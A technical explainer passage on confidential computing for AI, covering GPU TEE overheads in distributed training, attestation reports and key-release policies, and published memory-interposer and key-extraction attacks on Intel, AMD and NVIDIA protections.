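*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported far worse results in January 2025, before either company had published anything on training. The team, at the University of Southern California, used data parallelism to train two image classifiers (ResNet), two text-analysis models (BERT) and two versions of GPT-2. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average in the protected setting, and about 42 times as long for the GPT-2 models. On eight GPUs, the average was 16 times and the worst case was 81.8 times, a throughput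 loss of almost 99 percent.

NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that let several GPUs work inside one confidential virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption by running their own AES-GCM kernels on everything that one GPU sent to another. They checked these kernels against NVIDIA's real confidential mode on a single H100, where training times agreed within 16 percent for the image models and 1.3 percent on average for the language models. Because the check used only one GPU, it could not test the gradient traffic between GPUs that caused the slowdowns.

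The slowdowns follow from the number of times each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt something. A ring all-reduce among n GPUs takes 2 × (n − 1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. With k all-reduces per step, that makes

4 × k × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations. PyTorch, the framework they used, starts an all-reduce whenever it has filled a "bucket" with gradients, so that the exchange can overlap with the rest of the backward pass. ResNet-50 needed five all-reduces per step and GPT-2 XL needed 142, which comes to 60 and 1,704 operations on four GPUs.

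Raising the bucket limit to 400 megabytes cut the total overhead of protecting GPT-2 XL's transfers by 90 percent. With the default setting, training made 145 transfers averaging 44 megabytes. With the higher limit it made nine, each with 1.6 times the overhead. The job was still 3.03 times slower than normal on four GPUs and 1.62 times slower on two. A limit of 800 megabytes was worse than 400 because it removed only one more transfer and increased the overhead of those that remained.

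The later figures are lower mainly because the emulation encrypted traffic on the GPU's general-purpose cores, whereas Blackwell has dedicated circuits for this and Hopper, the generation the team had in mind, leaves the traffic unencrypted. The GPT-2 tests were also unusually harsh, because each GPU had enough memory for only one example per step and then exchanged up to 6 gigabytes of gradients. In the one test of fully sharded data parallelism, on two GPUs, the emulated encryption made GPT-2 XL's steps only 21 percent longer.

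The study therefore can't be used to estimate the overhead of confidential training today. Sending fewer, larger messages, as it recommends, may still help because real GPUs also incur a fixed delay on each exchange, but neither Confidential.ai nor Tinfoil reports trying larger buckets.

### From one server to the next

All the training results so far come from a single server with at most eight GPUs, which is enough to fine-tune many models. Pre-training, which builds a large model from scratch, can take thousands of GPUs, and most of them can communicate with one another only through network cards.

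Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA to move gradients between servers. RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card read and write a computer's memory without involving the CPU. GPUDirect extends this to the GPU's memory, so a gradient can go from one GPU through two network cards into another GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. The network card is an ordinary PCIe device outside the trusted boundary and has none of the session keys, so letting it read GPU memory would expose plaintext to it.

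The gradient has to pass through both servers' CPUs. It leaves the GPU through a bounce buffer, and software in the virtual machine decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the network, whose cables and switches are also untrusted. The other server decrypts it and encrypts it again for its own GPU. The CPUs encrypt or decrypt the same data four times, work that a direct transfer would avoid. RDMA software also relies on pinned memory for speed, but the Confidential.ai team found that confidential virtual machines on its server don't support pinned memory.

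No published benchmark covers a confidential training job on more than one server. The Confidential.ai team excluded transfers between servers from its measurements, and Lee and colleagues only predicted that encryption on the CPU would become the main bottleneck.

As a rough estimate, suppose many servers train copies of the 41-billion-parameter model, each splitting its copy over eight B200s. The gradients take up 82 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 10 per GPU, and an all-reduce over many servers makes each GPU send nearly twice that. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second could move the 20 gigabytes in 0.4 seconds. The encrypted path, at 10 gigabytes per second, would need about 2 seconds if it could send and receive at once, and 4 if it could not. A normal step takes 14 seconds, so the encrypted path would slow training noticeably but not ruinously, and less if part of the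 transfer overlapped with the backward pass.

This estimate leaves out network encryption and competition for CPU time, both of which would slow training further. Running several processes per GPU might help, since Yin and Wang got 34 gigabytes per second out of a B300 that way. Methods that exchange data inside every layer would slow down much more than this one, which exchanges data once per step.

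### Prefill and decode on separate machines

The same obstacle affects inference services that run prefill and decode on different servers. Operators separate the phases to give each the number and type of GPUs that suit it. The decode server can't continue the answer until it receives the KV cache that the prefill server computed, and the cache usually travels by RDMA.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces 2.7 gigabytes. At 50 gigabytes per second, one GPU could send this in 54 milliseconds. The encrypted path would take 270 milliseconds, and the cache needs a second such crossing to enter the receiving GPU. Splitting the cache over several GPUs would shorten both crossings. The user would notice the delay as a pause near the start of the answer.

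Competition between transfers may be a bigger problem than bandwidth. A decode server would constantly receive new caches, and these would compete with the small copies that return each generated token, as Yin and Wang saw when they restored caches within one server. The Confidential.ai team calls separated prefill and decode a harder integration problem under confidential computing, but did not measure it. An operator could avoid the network by running the two phases on different GPUs in one server and sending the cache over NVLink, but would lose much of the freedom to size each phase separately.

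The expected remedy is TDISP, which would let the network card and the GPU exchange data directly if both supported it.

### Whole racks

NVIDIA's NVL72 systems avoid part of the problem by extending NVLink beyond a single server. NVLink connects 72 GPUs in one rack, so GPUs in different servers of that rack can exchange data without a network card. VentureBeat reports a total NVLink bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second for the Blackwell-based GB300 NVL72 and 260 terabytes per second for its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

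NVIDIA's product page for Vera Rubin describes a single security domain that covers all 72 GPUs, the rack's 36 CPUs and the links between them. The page advertises "near-unencrypted performance" but gives no figures for the rack. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, July 2026) describes a Vera Rubin NVL72 at work in NVIDIA's laboratory. This confirms that the machine runs, but not that anyone has used it in confidential mode.

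Support for the Blackwell rack came later. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), dates NVIDIA's launch of "Confidential Bare Metal" to 21 October 2026. It also reports that NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and two eight-GPU Rubin systems, and that Google Cloud is bringing the support to its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 NVL72. The report doesn't specify which deployment mode each system uses. Bare metal is most likely for Grace Blackwell, because its Grace CPU is an Arm design and so has neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV-SNP to create a confidential virtual machine.

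"Bare metal" means that a tenant rents a whole physical machine and runs its own operating system directly on it. Under Confidential Bare Metal, the tenant therefore also runs the host software, which the cloud company runs in the arrangements described so far. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, but the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". The tenant is also responsible for maintaining everything from the operating system up and for verifying the environment.

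The bare-metal setup suits a laboratory that wants to run its newest model in somebody else's data centre, since it would trust its own staff with the weights anyway. It gives less protection to a hospital that sends patient records to the laboratory's model, because the laboratory's administrators control the host and nothing in the boundary NVIDIA describes stops them from reading the records. With a confidential virtual machine, the hardware also keeps out whoever administers the host.

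| System | What NVIDIA supports or has announced | Evidence of confidential use | Measured outside NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and B300, up to 8 GPUs | Confidential virtual machines with encrypted NVLink | Confidential.ai and Tinfoil ran models on them | Inference and training |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72, 72 GPUs | Support reported on 21 October 2026 | Google Cloud is extending support to A4X Max | Nothing published |
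| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | One security domain for the whole rack | None beyond NVIDIA's own description | Nothing published |

Sina (新浪网) also names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but this doesn't mean they offer it on a full rack. The same report says Cohere, which builds language models, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service.

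A protected rack would let a confidential job use 72 GPUs before it needed the network, compared with eight in a single server. The largest pre-training runs would still have to exchange gradients between racks, and NVIDIA's product page doesn't mention whether network cards can access GPU memory directly in any of the three deployment modes. A laboratory that wants to pre-train confidentially across racks would have to ask NVIDIA, then measure the speed itself.

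## What does an attestation report prove?

An attestation report is a list of hashes, version numbers and settings, signed by a genuine chip. It can help a laboratory that runs its model in someone else's data centre decide whether to send the key that decrypts the weights. How much the report proves depends on what the laboratory compares the list with.

### Who checks whom

The usual terms come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational document. It provides a shared vocabulary but no protocol that products have to follow.

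The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence, often with a certificate for its signing key. A reference value provider supplies the known-good hashes.

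In the laboratory's case, the attester is the confidential virtual machine with its GPU, and the endorsers are Intel and NVIDIA. The relying party is the laboratory's key broker, a program that holds the decryption key and releases it only under certain conditions. The laboratory supplies reference values for the software it built, and NVIDIA supplies those for the GPU's firmware. When the hospital sends records to a hosted model, the relying party is the hospital's client software.

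In the passport model, the attester can collect a signed result from the verifier and show it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier. A relying party can also verify the evidence itself. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a verifier for customers whose "trust model allows it". Those customers then compare the resulting token with their own policy.

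### One key release from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory has copied its encrypted weights to the data centre and started its software in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA GPU. The virtual machine creates a key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and requests from the broker the key that decrypts the weights. The broker sends back a nonce, a random number it has never used before.

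The virtual machine now needs a report from the CPU that covers both the nonce n and its own public key pk. A TDX report has 64 bytes of free space called report data, which is exactly the size of a SHA-512 hash, so the software can fill it with

r = SHA-512(n ‖ pk)

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. The TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential virtual machines, produces the report. As Schambach and colleagues describe, a separate Intel enclave on the host then signs it, with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The signed version is called a quote.

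Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, set out what the other fields mean. They work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, and their draft proposes a common format for verifiers' results. One field holds a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. Four runtime registers can record what loads afterwards, such as the kernel. Software can't write a chosen value into these registers, only extend them:

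new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. Other fields identify the physical platform, the TDX module and its security version, and show whether debug mode is on.

Next, software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs its report with an attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this key at boot from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. Five certificates connect the key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver, but the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the driver's, in case somebody has tampered with the driver. It also checks NVIDIA's online service for revoked certificates.

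The report contains 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and the GPU's boot firmware. The verifier uses these identifiers to fetch the matching reference manifests, which are NVIDIA-signed lists of permitted values. It checks the signatures on the manifests and then compares the measurements with the permitted values. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

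For the CPU, the verifier checks Intel's certificates and the platform's version, recomputes r, and compares the measurements with the laboratory's reference values. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the key for the weights with pk and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so the operator can relay the message without being able to decrypt it.

The hospital's client opens an encrypted connection, checks that the server's key for that connection matches the one in the report, and then sends the patient record.

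Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations of a TDX virtual machine with an H200, which took 1.16 seconds on average. That probably understates the time in production. The verifier was on the same host, with Intel's certificates already stored there. The team also skipped Intel's quote verification, because its pre-production system used a different Intel root key, and ignored unrecognised GPU measurements. The team nevertheless reports that it validated the full attestation chain.

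### A policy and the failures it prevents

The laboratory's policy might look like this:

| What the policy checks | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and certificates | Both chains end at root certificates the laboratory already holds, with none revoked | Software that imitates a chip, or a chip whose key the vendor has withdrawn |
| Nonce | Both reports cover the nonce from this request | A replayed report |
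| Report data | It equals the hash of the nonce and the key that will receive the secret | A relayed report |
| Debug settings | Debug mode is off on the CPU, and the GPU is in full confidential mode | A host that can read the memory of an otherwise correct virtual machine |
| Platform version | Intel lists it as up to date | Stale firmware with known flaws |
| Virtual machine's measurements | They match a release the laboratory still approves | Altered or withdrawn software |
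| GPU's measurements | All match NVIDIA's signed manifests | Altered or outdated GPU firmware |
| Platform identity | The machine is on the laboratory's list | A genuine chip in an attacker's hands |
| GPU connection | Approved software in the virtual machine collected the GPU's report over its own session | A genuine report from some other GPU |

In TDX's debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's private memory and processor state. The check for this mode is easy to forget because the report records the debug setting in its own field, so the software hashes can still match when debug mode is on.

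A replayed report is an old one that an attacker sends again. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, was vulnerable to this before its launch because its reports contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere indefinitely. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the report.

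A nonce doesn't stop a relay, in which the attacker passes the nonce to a genuine machine and returns that machine's fresh report. If r covered only the nonce, the attacker could attach their own public key to that report and receive the weights' key. So r also covers the genuine machine's public key. The attacker can still relay the messages, but the weights' key arrives encrypted for the genuine machine, and the attacker can't decrypt it.

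Freshness can also refer to the software rather than the report. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that both audits of the WhatsApp system criticised a lack of freshness, and describes the danger as continuing to use software that auditors had approved and later found to be flawed. A nonce can't prevent that, because a fresh report can accurately describe an old program. Whoever maintains the policy has to remove withdrawn releases from its list.

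Checking firmware versions also needs care. The WhatsApp client read AMD's patch level from a field that the firmware fills in itself, so old, compromised firmware could have reported a newer level. Meta fixed this by taking the level from a certificate signed by AMD and enforcing a minimum level set in the client's source code.

A relying party can also miss the warning by reading only the verifier's overall verdict. In Kostal and colleagues' sample token, the verdict is "affirming", although the details list the Intel platform as "OutOfDate" with two security advisories. They also list the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware as having no matching reference value. The token is made up, so it isn't evidence of how any verifier behaves. But the format evidently allows this combination, which the laboratory's policy would reject.

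### Do the CPU and GPU belong together?

The CPU and GPU each sign their own report, and neither signature identifies the other device. Suppose the host attaches a GPU with confidential mode off to the laboratory's virtual machine, then forwards the GPU challenge to a genuine confidential GPU in another server and returns that GPU's report. Each report would pass if checked separately, and the weights would go to the unprotected GPU.

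For a combined attestation, Intel's verification service collects independent evidence from the CPU and the GPU, checks the CPU's part, and forwards the GPU's part for verification. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU server "can be local or remote", so two valid results don't by themselves show that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine.

Current systems mostly rely on software inside the virtual machine to connect the CPU's evidence with the GPU's. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers (packaged programs) on confidential machines, makes the CPU the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report. Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement a composite device. Their example is a large router in which one "lead attester" collects evidence from the other modules and passes it to the verifier.

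The CPU's report shows which driver and checking software the virtual machine loaded. That software then opens its own encrypted session with the GPU, requests the GPU's report and sends data only under that session's keys. Even if the host connects the session to a genuine GPU in another building, that GPU holds the keys, so the host still can't read the data. For confidentiality, sending the data through the same session as the report matters more than having both chips in the same box.

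The software can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's:

r = SHA-512(n ‖ pk ‖ hash of the GPU's report)

Once the CPU has signed the hash, nobody can swap in another GPU report. But the CPU has only signed a number that the software gave it, so the hash doesn't help if the software never checked its session with the GPU.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a direct test of whether two TEEs are on the same machine. One TEE receives the client's request, and another, on what should be the same machine, generates the evidence. Each derives a key from a secret built into its machine. The second TEE encrypts the nonce with its key, and the first tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has sent the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. A CPU and a GPU from different makers share no such secret, so this method doesn't solve the GPU problem.

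Kostal and colleagues propose a format with a field where verifiers state whether all the components are "provably bound to each other": true, false or unknown. The field is optional, though, and its definition doesn't say how a verifier should establish the answer. The draft is limited to Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, and it is an individual proposal that the task force hasn't adopted.

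The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. Tensor parallelism sends such data between GPUs in every layer, so the draft's trust model doesn't fit an LLM split across eight GPUs. The laboratory would need a report from each GPU and some assurance about the links between them. On Hopper, it would also need reports from the switches, which handle plaintext.

TDISP should eventually strengthen the link between CPU and GPU, because the CPU's trusted component would take part in admitting the GPU. Until then, both the link and the laboratory's confidence in it depend on the software in the virtual machine.

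Neither chip's report shows who has physical control of the machine. According to heise online, an attacker could previously have used any compromised AMD processor to impersonate the WhatsApp service, because the client didn't check whether the processor was Meta's. Meta has since added controls on which processors the system trusts and published the identities of authorised hosts in external logs. The platform identity check in the example policy serves the same purpose and also limits the damage from forged reports, which the next section covers.

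### What the measurement leaves out

A hash covers only the data that went into it. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp system loaded a configuration file after taking its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used the file to set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux environment variable that makes programs load extra code when they start. That code could have copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now permits only safe characters in environment variables and rejects dangerous variables by name.

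The system also didn't measure the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables to a virtual machine, so a malicious host could have added fake devices with permission to read protected memory. Meta wrote a bootloader that checks the tables' signatures, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

Containers cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Many services use Kubernetes to start and manage containers across a group of machines. Confidential AI, whose employees benchmarked the B200, explains in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* that a report on a whole machine can't list containers that start after the machine launches. Two containers on one machine get the same attestation, even if one is the laboratory's model server and the other belongs to a rogue developer. A broker that checked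 only the launch measurements would give the weights' key to either.

The company sells a system that gives each workload an identity based on the code it runs. A container running a different program, or the same program with different arguments, can still get the encrypted weights but not the key. The identity can't come from the Kubernetes control plane, because the control plane is outside the trust boundary and could assign a false one.

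Schambach and colleagues also point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running container, even when the container is inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system adds a kernel module that measures each application and gives keys only to the application. It also disables memory dumps, so an administrator who gets in can't simply copy the keys. The additional check took about 15 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.16 seconds for the CPU and GPU checks.

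The hospital can't tell from a matching software measurement which model is answering, because model weights usually load after the virtual machine starts. To establish that, the measured software would have to check a hash of the weights and reject any that don't match.

### How a hash comes to mean something

The laboratory can check the 48-byte hash in the report because it built the software and knows what the hash should be. The hospital did not build the software it uses. If the service provider also supplies the expected hash, a match shows the hospital only that the provider is running what it says it is running.

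Publishing the source code helps only if someone can match the code to the hash. Reproducible builds make this possible by letting anyone with the same source and tools produce an identical image and calculate the measurement it should have. In practice, build tools often insert timestamps or arrange files in a different order, and a single changed byte gives a different hash. Trail of Bits says that outside researchers need to be able to reproduce Meta's images, and that Meta has made progress but full reproducibility "remains challenging".

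A public append-only log records every approved version. The provider can add entries but can't remove or change them without detection. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so a short proof can show that a given version is included. The proof needs about log₂ N hashes for a log of N entries, or about 20 for a million entries. A client can refuse to connect unless the server's measurement comes with such a proof.

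The log makes it risky for a provider to run a special version for one hospital, because that version would have to appear publicly. A provider can still log a bad version, so somebody has to read the new entries. Independent parties also have to compare copies of the log, since a provider could otherwise show different logs to different customers. NCC Group (2025), Meta's other auditor, included proofs of this kind in its review, for TEE images and for the prompts that instruct the language model. Logging prompts is sensible because changing one can change what a service does with a message without changing any program.

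The last step is an independent audit. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity, from a review that took 12 weeks of effort. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why.

An audit applies to the version the auditors read. An update changes the measurement, and the hospital needs someone to review the code changes. If the build isn't reproducible, the hospital also can't be sure that the machine runs the audited source code.

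### The right program can still leak

An attestation report identifies code but doesn't show whether that code is trustworthy. A program that openly saves every prompt for "quality monitoring" can still have a reproducible build and a logged hash, and pass every check in the example policy.

A program written in good faith may also contain a bug that lets an attacker take control of it by sending a malicious request. NVIDIA says its design for confidential containers doesn't cover such vulnerabilities.

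### After the report

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. A nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the nonce existed, but some values in the report may be much older. For example, the hash of a virtual machine's initial contents dates from launch, even if the virtual machine has been running for months.

Services differ in how often they repeat attestation. NVIDIA describes it as "typically a one-time startup event", so it doesn't delay individual requests. This suits a key broker, since a server needs the weights' key only when it loads the model. Meta's service produces a report for each connection because each user must decide separately whether to send a message.

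Verifiers can also issue reusable results, such as the sample token from Kostal and colleagues, which is valid for eight hours. Reuse saves work, but if Intel disclosed a serious flaw one hour after the token was issued, a relying party that checked only the token would keep accepting the machine for the remaining seven hours.

Repeating the check can reveal some changes, such as a restart with different software, a newly revoked certificate, or firmware that has become outdated since the last check. Adding a GPU to a running virtual machine also invalidates the old result, and Kostal and colleagues say systems must block such additions. Changes to the GPU's firmware are less of a concern because, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware prevents them between loading and the next reset.

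An attacker who takes over the model server through a software flaw is much harder to catch with attestation. The launch measurement stays the same, and the runtime registers change only when software extends them, so a new report would probably look just like the old one. Even if the broker detected a problem, it couldn't take back a key it had already released. It could only refuse the next request while the laboratory tried to get the machine shut down.

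## How have these protections been broken?

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signed it is secret. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such a key from a fully patched Intel server, using less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. In 2026, another team extracted the equivalent secret from an older AMD processor using only software. Attackers can also learn about prompts without breaking any protections, by watching the size and timing of messages or the order in which a program uses its memory.

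### Three attacks on server memory

The attacks that researchers disclosed in September and October 2025 all use an interposer, here a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory modules.

| Attack | Hardware attacked | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
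| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons, with DDR4 memory | An Intel attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeons, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace and that maintenance staff or a government could get the access it needs. An earlier attack by the same team, BadRAM (2024), made two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Intel and AMD fixed that in software, and AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses like these when a server starts. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM evades this check.

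WireTap only reads memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM interferes with it. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted the key within 45 minutes. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the team then extended the method to the DDR5 memory used with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

In that extension, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took their key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate", so installing every available patch would not have helped. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

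Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory. It can't hide them from an interposer, and Chuang and colleagues used one to recover signing keys from the OpenSSL library running inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the program, so an attacker could not use them to forge AMD attestation reports.

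These attacks required privileged access to the host's software as well as physical access to the machine, and an infrastructure operator has both. Chuang and colleagues modified the host's operating system, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) describes the Battering RAM attacker as privileged.

### What encrypted memory gives away

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. The ciphertext C in a server's memory depends only on the key K, the address a and the plaintext P:

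C = E(K, a, P)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. When a program keeps a yes-or-no setting at one address, an observer who has learned which ciphertext means "yes" can recognise it from then on without knowing the key. The method works best on data with few possible values, and Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary of ciphertexts for such data. A long prompt or a file of model weights is much harder to read this way, which is one reason attackers look for keys instead.

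Deterministic encryption also leaves memory open to replay. If an attacker puts old ciphertext back at the address it came from, it decrypts correctly to the old data. A freshness check would catch this by verifying that each read returns the last value written. The encrypted path between the CPU and GPU has such a check, but server memory encryption does not.

Intel's original SGX for personal computers did better because it changed an input to the encryption with every write. But it protected at most 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte for the server version. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and keeping an eight-byte counter for each block to vary its encryption would take up an eighth as much space as the data. The processor would also have to protect the counters from replay.

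A fix would require new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine of existing processors with a microcode update, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it lists that mode for fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, while the Battering RAM team attacked third-generation machines. Intel also doesn't claim that the mode stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail.

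### Why a stolen key is worse than leaked memory

An attacker who reads one server's memory learns what that server is processing, but only while they have access. A stolen attestation key still works after the interposer is removed, including on other computers. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap team as saying that a stolen key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". Even a computer without an Intel processor can present a forged attestation report.

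The laboratory's key broker releases the key to the model weights after attestation. The forger receives the broker's nonce and writes a report containing the nonce, the forger's own public key, and the software measurements the laboratory expects. The report also lists debug mode as off and the platform as up to date. Because the signature is valid, the broker sends the weights' key to an unprotected machine.

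An attacker with a stolen key can pass nearly every CPU check in the example policy. The exception may be the platform identity check, because Intel certifies keys for individual machines. If the laboratory accepts only certain machines, a key stolen from any other server is useless. But this restriction doesn't protect the laboratory from the operator of the accepted machines, who can steal a key from one of them.

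Protecting the attestation key would not be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes share one master key inside SGX enclaves. They used a private key extracted from one node's enclave, not Intel's attestation key, to obtain the master key. A laboratory that puts the same weights on hundreds of servers has a similar problem, since a thief needs to steal them from only one server.

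### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking it by combining a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer with a forged report from the CPU. They tested this on dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX virtual machines, with two applications, a programming notebook host and a language model front end. Both passed attestation for NVIDIA confidential computing while running without any TEE protection.

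*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes the weakness to NVIDIA's reports, which are not bound to a particular virtual machine, and lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 GPUs as affected. Software inside the virtual machine normally links the GPU's report to that machine, and only the CPU's report shows that the approved software is running. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore substitute fake software that fetches a GPU report from anywhere.

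Putting a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report wouldn't help, because the forger can compute the hash too. Even a GPU report that named its virtual machine wouldn't protect the data. Prompts and weights pass through the CPU's memory as plaintext on their way to the GPU, so a fake virtual machine could copy them before they reached any GPU. TEE.fail doesn't break the GPU's own memory protection, but it shows that a remote user has no good reason to rely on that protection once an attacker has the CPU's key.

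### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to prevent these attacks. Intel points to a 2021 publication that had already described the limits of its server memory encryption, and it did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and AMD gave the same answer about Battering RAM.

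The companies published these limits in advance, and no design can withstand every physical attack. But excluding physical attacks conflicts with the usual reason for buying confidential computing. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by employees of Confidential.ai, explains that the same company normally hosts the hardware and runs the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers from that company's hypervisor, but it relies on the company to leave the running hardware alone. That is reasonable if the customer fears a hacker who has broken into the cloud or an administrator who works remotely, but much less so if the customer fears the cloud company itself.

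The exclusion matters even more when the hospital runs the laboratory's model in its own server room, because hospital staff can open the server at any time. Some blockchain networks are similarly exposed because they accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. NVIDIA's threat model also assumes protection against interposers on the memory bus, which the CPU makers do not promise.

AMD has not applied the exclusion consistently. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the small controller that manages keys and signs reports. AMD said this attack was also outside its threat model, but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It may have done so because firmware could fix this flaw, whereas fixing the memory attacks requires new hardware.

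#### Guards and the cost of an attack

The attacker has to open a server and install equipment in it. The guards, cameras and access logs at large data centres are a serious obstacle to an outsider or a single dishonest technician, but not to the operator itself if the company decides to carry out the attack or a government orders it to cooperate.

Supporters of confidential computing can also argue that physical attacks don't scale. The circuit board costs only €50, but an attacker has to fit one to every server they want to watch. The TEE.fail equipment could observe only one memory channel at a time, on machines that need at least 16 for TDX. Reading every customer's prompts across thousands of servers this way would be slow and hard to hide. The argument is much weaker for model weights, which a thief needs to steal only once, and for attestation keys, because one key can support any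 number of forged reports until verifiers stop accepting it.

#### Proving where a machine is

Since TEE.fail was disclosed, some services have begun to check where their hardware is, according to Chuang and colleagues. *Proof of Cloud (2025)* proposes giving assurance that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse machines to defend against physical attacks. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. A stricter policy releases secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure.

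These checks would stop someone from using a key stolen from a server at home to impersonate a machine in a well-guarded data centre. They work by showing customers whom they are trusting with the hardware, so they help a hospital that trusts a large cloud company's physical security a lot, but do almost nothing for a laboratory that sees the same company as the likely thief.

#### Revoking the key

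Intel and AMD could revoke a stolen key, and verifiers would then reject signatures made with it. But someone has to discover the theft first, which is difficult if the attack leaves no trace. Withdrawing trust from every vulnerable processor wouldn't require evidence of a theft, but it would make much of the current confidential cloud unusable.

Verifiers have also been slow to reject hardware with known flaws. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after the ÆPIC Leak and SGX.Fail disclosures of 2022.

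### Flaws that need only software

Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, falls within the vendors' threat model. It requires full control of the host and the ability to change the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an operator can do remotely through the server's management computer. It extracts the root seed from which the processor derives its signing keys. Earlier researchers had obtained such seeds by disturbing the processor's voltage, which generally meant opening the server.

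AMD had designed these keys to survive the failure of old firmware. The AMD Secure Processor hashes the root seed repeatedly and uses the result to derive the signing key. Leaving out some steps, for firmware version v it computes

seed(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

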